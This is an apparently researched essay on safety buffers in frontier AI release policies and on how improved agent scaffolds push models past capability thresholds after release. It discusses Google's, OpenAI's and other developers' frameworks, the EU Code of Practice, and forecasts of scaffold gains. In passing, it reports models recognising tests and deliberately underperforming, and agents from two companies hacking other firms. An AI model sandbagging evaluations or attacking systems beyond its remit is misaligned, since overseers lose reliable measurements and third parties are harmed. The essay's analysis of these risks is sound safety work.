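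By October 2026, Google was less sure how far its newest model was from the thresholds. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers Argon, which Google described as a significant step up in dangerous abilities. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the report's conclusion that Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the CCLs for cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as the tracked level for evading oversight. This conclusion is more cautious than the earlier statement that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached the cyber CCL, but it does not say that Argon had reached either CCL.

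Google responded with safeguards that included automated filters, monitoring of the model's written reasoning, and action against the accounts of people who misuse it. These can still help if a later scaffold makes Argon more capable than the tests showed, although someone may find a way around them.

The Argon report has a general section on elicitation and a separate one for cyber. According to thezvi, Argon is also much better than earlier models at recognising when it is being tested, and the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. If a model deliberately does worse in a test, the result understates what it can do, and the buffer has to cover that error as well as any gain from later scaffolds. In its weapons tests, Google examined whether the model was deliberately underperforming.

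A detailed report can still leave the buffer hard to judge. The Argon report is 217 pages long, yet thezvi complains that he often had no way to tell what its scores meant and found its table of thresholds confusing. He also says that developers increasingly run a range of tests and then make an overall judgment. In his view, this works at a company that takes safety seriously and fails completely at one that treats it as a formality. He thinks the major companies' decisions have been reasonable so far, but that none of them will commit to anything.

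Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, two weeks after it made Argon widely available, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Carbon scored 71% on the cybersecurity benchmark CWE-bench, compared with Argon's 68%. Google gave Carbon to selected cybersecurity experts first and said it used the same layers of safeguards as Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, announced a general release on 10 November.

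When releases are this close together, a company that fully assesses every new model may test every few weeks, so a small gap between the alert threshold and the capability level it warns of could be enough to cover the progress from one model to the next. But assessing new models does little to detect what users could do with Argon and better scaffolds unless Google also tests its newest scaffolds on Argon.

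### Testing early and testing the final model

In a forum post written after OpenAI tested its o1 model, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, described two ways to avoid releasing a dangerous model. A developer can test the model itself before release, or it can test a similar, older model against a threshold so conservative that if the older model stays below it, the new one is very unlikely to be dangerous.

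A developer that tests the finished model doesn't need a buffer for further training, but it has to fit the tests in before release. Stein-Perlman thought this was going badly at OpenAI. The company had rushed its tests of GPT-4o because it didn't want to delay the release, which he considered reasonable. It then tested a weak, unfinished version of o1, which did worse on some tests than the earlier o1-preview. OpenAI didn't seem to have a buffer to cover the difference, so he thought it would probably fail to notice a dangerous model unless the danger was obvious. He credited the company for publishing results that didn't look good.

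Testing an older model gives staff more time, but the result is useful only if the buffer is large enough to cover whatever changes before release. Stein-Perlman counted Google among the companies that take this approach. He complained that, as far as he knew, it hadn't yet made its thresholds or buffers concrete.

Google has since answered part of this criticism. It now promises a full assessment before a new model's first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It has also kept the alert thresholds, combining the two plans. In principle, this handles later scaffolds better than either plan alone, because a developer that tests exactly the model it releases can keep the whole gap for improvements made after release.

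Google may not reserve the whole buffer for scaffolding improvements. It treats versions that come mainly from the same original training run as one model, and it may check a later version less thoroughly if that version doesn't seem much more capable. Several small model improvements could therefore use up some of the buffer before anyone builds a new scaffold.

The framework still doesn't specify how large the buffer is. It says only that alert thresholds come "marginally earlier" than CCLs, which suggests a small gap meant to last until the next assessment. That might be enough if Google tests another model within weeks, but it would be much less reassuring for a model that stays available for a year while people keep improving the software around it.

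## The EU Code of Practice and other developers' frameworks

Google and Anthropic each decided for themselves whether to keep a safety buffer and how much to reveal about it. In the European Union, a company that signs the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promises the regulator that it will have one. The Code is a guide to meeting some of the duties in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The buffer must allow for both poor testing and improvements made after the test, but the company chooses its size. Most other developers' published policies offer less.

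### What the Code requires of the buffer

The Code's safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most advanced ones on the EU market. The AI Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5–15 companies.

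Signatories to the EU Code of Practice must consider at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers that work like capability thresholds, with at least one tier above the level the model has reached. They then judge whether the risk is acceptable, leaving what the Code calls a safety margin.

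The Code's margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk". It must account for changes in the sources of risk, such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment". It must also account for weaknesses in the assessment, such as under-elicitation, and for the chance that someone will get around the safeguards. Unlike Anthropic's sixfold buffer, the Code's margin was therefore meant from the start to cover later improvements.

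The Code gives no number, unit or formula for the margin. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing the risk, which explains what the margin is for but not how big it should be. METR (2025) outlines a framework based on the Code and lists "appropriate safety margins" without specifying a size. One company could leave a margin of 5 points and another 25, and both could argue that they had complied.

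The Code also doesn't specify how to combine different kinds of error. Take the earlier hypothetical model, which scores 38% on tasks where danger starts at 60%. Suppose its developer expects later scaffolds to add up to 10 points and thinks its testers may have missed another 8. Adding these gives a margin of 18 points, so any model scoring below 42% would pass. If the developer treats them as independent errors that may partly cancel out, it could use

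√(10² + 8²) ≈ 12.8 points,

and models scoring up to about 47% would pass. Simple addition is safer here, because a new scaffold can only raise the best available score and so cannot cancel out a testing error. The model at 38% passes either way, and the scaffold that adds 25 points still takes it over the line.

The Code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example of what companies can consider, which suggests a way to choose the size of the margin. A developer could compare the score each of its last few models got at release with the best score anyone had reached with that model on the same tasks a year later. If the gains were 6, 9 and 15 points, a 10-point margin for the next model would be hard to defend. A new kind of scaffold could still add more than 15 points, but the regulator would have some evidence to check the margin against.

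### Which scaffolds belong in the test

A better original test leaves less for the safety margin to cover. The Code calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include better scaffolds and tools, more computing power while the model runs, fine-tuning, and careful prompts. Testers must at least match the elicitation that attackers in the company's risk scenarios could achieve.

They must also match the scaffolds and tools that people are likely to use with the model. These include any that the company is planning or considering, and any that people already use with similar models, if the company knows about them and can't rule out a similar use. The test could therefore include a coding agent that someone built around a competitor's model.

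All of these scaffolds already exist or are in the company's plans, so the safety margin has to cover anything outsiders invent later. It also has to cover what testers miss for lack of time, since the Code suggests a minimum of only 20 business days for most tests.

### What prompts a new assessment

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify why the risk is acceptable, and describe in detail the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer could write that its justification fails if anyone gets the model to score above 55% on a certain set of tasks. The AI Office normally receives the full report, while the public may get only a summary. This is an improvement on Google's unpublished buffer,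 because the regulator can at least examine the margin.

The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. The Code's examples include access to additional tools, an increase in the computing used to run the model, a material change in how people build it into other systems, and better methods of testing. A powerful new scaffold could fit several of these descriptions even if the model's parameters haven't changed. Anthropic's and Google's policies have no comparable trigger.

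The company first has to find out about the scaffold. Signatories promise to monitor their models after release, and the Code suggests watching software repositories, public forums and leaderboards. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. These evaluators can then try new scaffolds and report what they find.

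The Code sets no fixed deadline for the update. The company should finish it within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem, but if it is changing the model itself, it must finish before the changed version goes on the market. The Code is much stricter about reporting harm than about reassessing a model that has become more dangerous. A company whose model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach must send an initial report within five days.

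A signatory must also send an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases new models every few weeks could often use the second exception. The six-month rule also stops applying once a model is no longer among the company's most capable, though customers may keep using the model with better scaffolds. The company then has to rely on its monitoring to notice that an update is due.

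A company can also avoid some of the work by showing that its model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It compares the two on simple benchmarks and allows for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", though the Code again doesn't specify the size. This comparison may miss the effect of a new scaffold. If the scaffold adds 20 points to both models, they remain equally capable, but the original reason for considering them safe may no longer hold.

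### Legal force and enforcement

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's requirements are legally binding. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can sign the Code and show that they comply with the Act by following it. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in another way. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta isn't listed as a signatory, so it hasn't committed to the Code's safety margin, though the Act still applies to it.

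The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now request technical documents, test models itself, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under the Act.

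Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August. It reports that one group covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release, and that another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The monitoring questions are relevant to later scaffolds because a company that doesn't monitor its released models can't know when to reassess them. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

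Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered these incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked both companies in November for more information, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response. Uuk also describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

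The letter's concern applies strongly to safety margins, because the AI Office would need its own view of how fast scaffolds are improving to challenge a margin as too small. In a July 2025 statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the chapter, the experts who led the drafting warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier. They wanted a dedicated unit for this and 100 staff working on AI safety. According to Mätzler, the Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

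### How SaferAI scored the companies

The Code covers what companies have promised a regulator, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what twelve developers had promised in their own published policies. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored each policy from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher gave each initial score, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

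One of SaferAI's criteria is how a company allows for post-training enhancements when it assesses a model's abilities. Most of the companies it rated didn't describe this at all. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50% each, which SaferAI gives for a structured approach with important gaps. Anthropic earned its score by explicitly considering widely accessible enhancements.

| What SaferAI looked for | Highest scores | Other results |
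|---|---|---|
| Elicitation as thorough as an attacker's | OpenAI 90%; Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| A set schedule for repeating tests | Anthropic 100%; Naver 90% | Seven companies at 10% or below |
| Allowance for post-training enhancements | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Most companies silent |
| Monitoring of outside changes that affect risk | Google DeepMind 50%; Meta 25% | Ten companies at 10% or below |

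The highest-scoring companies describe how they test a model's current abilities much better than how they allow for later improvements by others. OpenAI scores highest on elicitation but below 50% on enhancements. The last row is also relevant because one of the outside changes SaferAI had in mind was the falling cost of eliciting a model's abilities.

SaferAI weights its criteria by importance, but the criterion on enhancements has little effect on a company's total. It belongs to a group called risk treatment, which counts for a quarter of the overall score and includes at least a dozen other criteria. Overall scores are low, ranging from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

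Anthropic's scores are also out of date. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before the company rewrote it in February 2026, so its score on enhancements, one of the two best, is based on rules that no longer apply.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether a policy contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company with a tiny buffer and a clear explanation might score better than one with a large, undocumented buffer. A company may also do more than it publicly promises. The scores are therefore good evidence that companies rarely tell outsiders how they allow for later scaffolds, but weak evidence of how well they do it.

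### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has changed what prompts a new test. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. This was stricter than Anthropic's fourfold rule, but neither rule accounted for later scaffolds.

The second version, from April 2025, replaced the doubling rule with a list of the kinds of deployment that need an assessment. These include new frontier models, agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model. If OpenAI builds a much better agent around an old model, it should therefore assess the two together, even if only its own staff will use the agent. The list doesn't clearly cover an outsider who builds the same agent, although it could be just as dangerous.

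OpenAI tests models in two stages. It first runs automated tests, on which reaching a preset score indicates that a model may have reached a capability threshold, and then investigates further to check whether it has. The preset score resembles an alert threshold, but OpenAI doesn't describe a gap between it and the capability threshold, an omission that AI Lab Watch criticized.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level of danger, and during development too for one that reaches "Critical". Reaching High therefore gives OpenAI some warning and time to prepare for Critical. No earlier level gives similar warning before High, where a claim that the model is unable to cause serious harm is no longer enough to justify release. A model just below High could be released without the safeguards that High requires, and a modest improvement in its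 scaffold could then take it over the threshold.

OpenAI expected to rely less on such claims over time. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would increasingly depend on "having the right real-world safeguards in place". If OpenAI applies safeguards before it is sure a model needs them, a mistake about later scaffolds matters less.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns about Astra's cyber abilities and an incident in which the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. OpenAI introduced closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Axios'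 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that much of the research on Astra and cyberattacks remained on hold until it could meet a tougher security standard. These changes protect against dangerous models during development, but they don't address better scaffolds built around models that OpenAI has already released.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, sets out risk tiers for the same four risks as the Code. These include manipulation and loss of control, which the older Preparedness Framework doesn't track as separate categories. The document also has sections on reporting about models and on deciding whether a risk is acceptable. As a signatory to the Code, OpenAI has to include a safety margin in that decision, even if the Preparedness Framework doesn't require one.

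### Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

Microsoft comes closest to a rule for later scaffolds. It promises to repeat its initial tests on the models its policy covers at least every six months, to see what better fine-tuning and tools have added, and to follow up with a deeper assessment if the tests show advanced abilities. This covers the case where the model is unchanged but the software around it is new, and it limits how long a gain can go unnoticed. However, Microsoft doesn't say how far below a threshold a model must be to stay under it for those six months. In the hypothetical example, a model released at 55% would reach the danger level in less than two months if scaffolds added 3 points a month.

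Amazon's policy is simpler. In a passage quoted by METR, Amazon promises to apply safeguards when its tests show that a model "has crossed" a critical threshold. If Amazon used the 60% line from the example, a model scoring 59% would not trigger the safeguards. Amazon has signed the Code, so in Europe it must add a safety margin, which this wording doesn't include.

Meta defines its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters in its policy. It promises to stop development if a model reaches the highest threshold and nothing can reduce the risk. Stelling and colleagues object that this measures danger relative to what is already available, rather than how much harm the model could do. Later scaffolds make this problem worse, because if the same scaffold let Meta's model and several competitors' models help with an attack, none of them would uniquely enable it,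 even though the world would be more dangerous. Meta's policy does recognise that circumstances can change after a test, noting that the cost of misuse may become less of a barrier over time.

### Why developers avoid a number

Microsoft explains its reasons most explicitly. It uses descriptions of ability instead of numerical thresholds because they offer flexibility "at a time of nascent and evolving understanding", as quoted by METR. Anthropic similarly thought the science was too immature to support a precise buffer, and Google wants to adjust its buffer as the pace of progress changes. These are reasonable objections to setting a permanent number, but they are weaker objections to giving a dated estimate with a range of uncertainty.

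Companies publish numbers for other things that are hard to measure. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One of its thresholds for AI that improves itself is a generation's progress in AI models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI can choose these figures by deciding what it considers unacceptable, whereas later events can show that a buffer was too small.

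A California law gives companies a legal reason, which their policies don't mention, to be vague about their buffers. The law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Proving that a company had missed a 20-point buffer would be much easier than proving that its buffer was not "appropriate". Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but they consider this part of the accountability that the policies are supposed to provide.

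xAI's experience shows how awkward a number can become. Its draft policy included specific capability thresholds, and in July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final policy, released in August, no longer contained them. Stelling and colleagues don't establish why xAI took them out, and the company may have had good technical reasons. But without the draft, outsiders would not have known that the model had exceeded any limit at all.

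## Converting post-release gains into training compute

Companies have some reason to call the science too immature for a numerical buffer, because gains on different tests are hard to compare. A 10-point gain on a coding test may matter far more, or far less, than a 10-point gain on a biology test. In their 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues tried to express all such gains in a common unit, the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. A developer could compare that figure with a buffer in effective compute, such as Anthropic's sixfold gap. But the conversion works worst for agent scaffolds, and later researchers have mostly forecast test scores directly.

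### The four steps

The survey's unit is the compute-equivalent gain. In principle, a researcher would calculate it like this.

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C, as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance p.
2. Add the enhancement to the same model and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that an equally efficient training run would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
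4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, suppose a model trained with 10 units of compute scores 40%, and a new prompting method raises its score to 55%. If a model without the method would need 50 units to score 55%, the compute-equivalent gain is 50/10, or 5.

Davidson and colleagues looked through published papers for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. They didn't train or test any models themselves. Toolformer, a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on factual knowledge and arithmetic. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The same tools gave Toolformer no significant advantage in translation, even though one of them was a translation system.

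If the papers contained no such pair, the survey sometimes assumed that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. If tenfold compute adds b points and the enhancement adds g points, the formula is

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g/b).

### One agent, two estimates

The survey's main scaffolding example is LATS (Language Agent Tree Search). At each stage of a task, the scaffold prompts the model for several possible next actions and tries them. It rates each one using the results, the model's evaluation and notes on earlier failures, and explores the most promising branches further.

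On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than GPT-4 with basic prompting. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times that of GPT-3.5, so the survey gives LATS a gain of more than 10. This figure is uncertain because GPT-4's published HumanEval scores vary. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* lists four, ranging from 67% to 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, which is far above the lowest of these scores and about equal to the highest.

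LATS also uses much more computing while it runs. The survey assumed five options at each of eight levels, with two calls to the model for each option:

8 × 5 × 2 = 80.

It therefore put the cost at about 80 times that of a single answer. Lifland and colleagues checked with the developers of LATS, who confirmed that it was about 168 times. Some of the improvement may come just from making so many attempts. An older OpenAI coding model scored 47% on HumanEval with one try and 92% when it had 100 tries and only one had to be correct, although that assumes someone can pick out the right answer. Even 168 times the price of a single answer may be very little money for a person who wants to do one harmful thing.

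HotpotQA, which asks questions that require several facts, gives a much larger estimate. A simpler agent called ReAct scored 32 on it and LATS scored 71, a gain of 39 points. With ordinary prompting, GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by 15 points, so the survey took 15 points to be worth ten times the compute:

10^(39/15) = 10^2.6 ≈ 400.

The survey calls this estimate very uncertain because only two models show how fast scores rise with compute. If the true rate were 20 points instead of 15, the gain would be about 90, and if it were 10 points, about 7,900. The summary table omits the estimate of 400 and lists only the "more than 10" from HumanEval.

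A careful developer will already have tested its model with a decent scaffold, so the safety buffer depends on how much the next scaffold adds to that one. Lifland and colleagues calculate this for HotpotQA, where LATS scored 10 points more than Reflexion, an agent published seven months earlier. On the same uncertain scale, that gain is equivalent to slightly less than five times the training compute.

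### The survey's results

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning took little compute for most of them, but the compute needed to run the model varied widely.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
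| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| LATS agent | More than 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science papers | About 5 on science; more than 67 on maths | About 10% | 1 |

Little of this evidence comes from scaffolds. The survey's table has three scaffolding entries, and two of them had too little data to estimate a gain. The claim that most enhancements are worth more than five times the training compute therefore rests mainly on evidence from tools, prompts, fine-tuning and ways of choosing among answers.

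Davidson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that developers could use a safety buffer, for example by lowering the success rate that counts as passing a task, or the number of tasks a model must pass. They thought monitoring customers' use of the model could partly replace the buffer. The survey doesn't use its estimates to recommend a buffer size. It lists the yearly rate of improvement, and whether the total gain has a ceiling, as questions for later research.

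### Where the unit breaks down

The survey relied on test results from other people's papers, and researchers who invent a technique tend to report the tests on which it does well. They may also compare it with a poor alternative. The original paper on step-by-step reasoning used a very large Google model that had been trained on too little data for its size. A smaller model using step-by-step reasoning would have had more trouble matching a better-trained model of that size, so the estimated gain was too high. The survey found smaller gains with newer models, and Lifland and colleagues put them at about 1.5 on several tasks.

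A large ratio can also mean that extra training does very little for a task. The fine-tuning on science papers produced an estimated gain of 1,700 on a hard maths test. When the model also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, the estimate rose to 1.2 million. On science and maths questions from a broader exam, the corresponding figures were 5 and 12. Davidson and colleagues consider some of the higher figures implausible. The 1.2 million mostly reflects how little extra training helps on the hard maths test, so a developer who took it literally would wrongly conclude that no buffer could be large enough.

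A developer also can't simply multiply the gains. Two enhancements worth 10 each would give 100 if they were independent, but less if they fix some of the same mistakes. The survey suggests that returns probably diminish, though it found few papers that tested enhancements both separately and together. In one of the few available cases, however, Lifland and colleagues estimate that ReAct alone was worth about 4 on HotpotQA, LATS alone about 400, and the two together about 1,800, slightly more than their product. This estimate is weak evidence because it uses the same two-model scale as before, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't count on gains overlapping.

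The most serious difficulty for safety buffers is that a model without a scaffold can't attempt an agent task at all. In the login-page example, it couldn't open the file or run the tests, so it would score zero however much compute went into its training. C′ therefore does not exist, and the ratio is undefined. The same is true of breaking into a computer over a network. As a result, the unit can't be used to measure gains on many of the tasks for which later scaffolds are most worrying.

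Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two scaffolds on the same agent test instead. C′ would then be the compute that a model with the old scaffold would need to match the original model with the new scaffold. This repair is sensible, and it makes the comparison that a buffer needs. But it requires testing both scaffolds on a family of models of different sizes whose training compute is known, and companies now rarely publish the training compute of their leading models.

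### The SaferAI forecast

A buffer also depends on how fast gains accumulate. In March 2024, Lifland and colleagues published a rough forecast to help SaferAI assess the risks of open-weight and stolen models. They described it as context for planned experiments and warned that it contained a lot of guesswork.

They began with the survey's estimates, added more, and adjusted each one to an imaginary "average task". A web-browsing tool worth 20 on question answering became worth 8, because it helps with only some kinds of task. They then combined the enhancements of each type, using an exponent between 0 and 1 to allow for overlap. Tools already stood at 9 when Toolformer appeared, for example. Lifland and colleagues valued Toolformer at 7 and chose an exponent of 0.3, so the new total was

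9 × 7^0.3 ≈ 16.

They combined the five types in a similar way. The largest total counts in full, the next is raised to the power 0.6, the one after that to 0.6², and so on. By October 2023, the totals were 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. Putting these into the formula gives

169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.216 × 16^0.13 ≈ 45,000.

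Lifland and colleagues fitted a line to the combined total over time and found growth of about tenfold a year. At that rate, enhancements would use up a sixfold buffer in about nine months. The result depends heavily on the exponent of 0.6, which they chose by judgement. An exponent of 0.3 gives about fourfold growth a year, and 0.8 gives about fortyfold. Anthropic's later informal estimate of threefold a year is lower than all of these.

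We can learn surprisingly little about scaffolds from the forecast. Their total of 44 contributes a factor of only 2.3 in the formula, but a total of 46 would have ranked them above prompting and contributed a factor of about 4. LATS alone raised the total from 7 to 44, and it costs 168 times as much to run, which exceeds the limit of 100 times that Lifland and colleagues set in their definition of an enhancement.

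The researchers discuss several errors that could bias the estimate in either direction. Spending on running enhanced models rose over time, so the trend overstates what better techniques achieve at a constant cost. But the analysis also leaves out enhancements whose gains nobody could convert into training compute. The researchers expected these errors to roughly cancel out but had no measurements to confirm it.

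The trend also combines results from different models, whereas a buffer has to cover the gains a single model gets as techniques improve. Each model's gain may have a limit. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any practical set of enhancements could make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, so they think its gain on that task must stay below 10,000. A combined gain of 45,000 is hard to reconcile with that limit, even allowing for the difference in models and tasks.

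They cautioned readers against taking the tenfold figure too seriously and tentatively recommended that future work forecast performance directly. That seems right. The figure is useful as a warning that gains could be large within a year, but it would be a poor basis for a rule for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

### Forecasting scores at two levels of effort

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, took the direct approach and left compute out. They first used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, a score based on people's choices between the answers of two models. They then used the rating to predict the model's score on an agent test:

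rating = a × date + b
score = σ(c × rating + d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The σ function is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100%. The researchers found a, b, c and d by fitting the two equations to past models. To check the method, they fitted it to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones. For the leading models, the predictions were typically off by about 9.5 percentage points. However, this check used ordinary question-and-answer tests, and the predictions sometimes reached only two months ahead.

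The researchers made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For the low forecast, they ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. For the high forecast, they added the best published results, which usually came from scaffolds that used more compute or had special instructions for the test. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. If a developer had tested the model only in the simple scaffold, a 20-point buffer would not have covered this gain of about 29 points.

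Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores reported by the end of 2025, which can be compared with the forecasts for January 2026.

| Test | Low forecast | High forecast | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.13 |

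The high forecast was 6 points too high for software repairs and 16 points too low for hacking. Forecasting too low is much worse for a safety buffer. Pimpale and colleagues noted that their low and high forecasts for Cybench were only 11 points apart, and thought this was probably because people had put far less effort into that test. A small gap between today's scaffolds may therefore mean only that nobody has tried very hard to improve them yet. The RE-Bench forecast was also too low, although the 1.13 comes from only five of the seven problems.

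Forecasters made a similar mistake about hacking. Epoch AI reports on a survey of 421 forecasters, whose median guess for Cybench, a hacking test, was 62%. Some of them had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on it. The same group's median guess for RE-Bench, 1.1, was almost exactly right.

These outcomes show how far a reasonable forecast can miss within a year, even with recent data and a method that had passed its own check. They combine better models with better scaffolds, so they don't isolate how much any one model improved after release.

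### The simple scaffold caught up

The low forecast of 54% was even further off. SWE-bench runs a version of its test that gives every model only a command line and a basic loop, a simpler scaffold than the one Pimpale and colleagues used. On this version, the best model solved 76.8% of the problems and ten models solved at least 70%, according to *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026).

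Pimpale and colleagues had forecast that leading models would not reach 90% in a simple scaffold until January 2028. By 1 September 2026, the best score with the same minimal agent was 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Some of that score may come from answers leaking into training data, since the problems are public. But leaks are unlikely to fully explain such a large forecasting error.

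The researchers had warned that their forecasts didn't account for models that reason at length before answering. Most of the top ten in February ran at a high reasoning setting. Such a model can do some of the planning and checking that an elaborate scaffold used to provide. The forecasts implied a 33-point gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds in January 2026. The best reported scores, 80.9% and 76.8%, were only about 4 points apart, although they came from different test runs.

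If this held generally, developers could use smaller buffers for newer models, because a basic test would already find most of what they can do. Some evidence from a harder coding test supports the idea. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares a bare command line with Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding scaffold. Codex raised GPT-5's score by 25 points, but the later GPT-5.4's by only about 4. However, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 still gained nearly 15 points, from 37.4% to 52.1%, so a developer would have to check each model separately.

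### Scaffold comparisons from 2026

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested the idea more directly and got the opposite result. It ran five recent models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and tool use. The researchers had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds. The choice of scaffold changed that model's score by as much as 28 points.

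The gains also depended on which company made the model. On the harder questions, a scaffold in which several copies of a model plan, act and rate each other's work beat the simple ReAct loop for Anthropic's models, but not for Google's or OpenAI's. A buffer based on how much a scaffold helped one company's model could therefore be badly wrong for another's.

Some of these differences arise because a scaffold changes how a model works. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares scaffolds on CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce published research by running its code. Claude Opus 4.5 took its answer from an image of a chart in 3% of runs with one scaffold and 62% with another. Such a change doesn't resemble the effect of extra training, so expressing it as a multiple of training compute could be misleading even if someone could calculate the multiple.

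Other gains may come mainly from spending more to run the agent. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a small change to an agent's instructions that raised its average scores in all four comparisons on a set of interactive puzzles and in seven of eight on a set of mazes, but made little difference on command-line tasks. The modified agent cost more to run, and the researchers could not tell whether it used its information better, did more computing, or both. The cause of Epoch AI's gains is also unclear. In February 2026, it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and limits on text at the same time, and its *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly. This is useful evidence that an evaluator can underestimate existing models, but the increase cannot be attributed to the scaffold alone.

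These comparisons report differences in scores, which a developer can compare directly with an action line on the same test. But most of them compare scaffolds that were available at about the same time, so they show only how much a tester could miss by choosing the wrong one. A buffer must also cover scaffolding improvements made after release. To estimate those, researchers would have to keep one model fixed and retest it with the best scaffolds of each later period, as Lifland and colleagues proposed.

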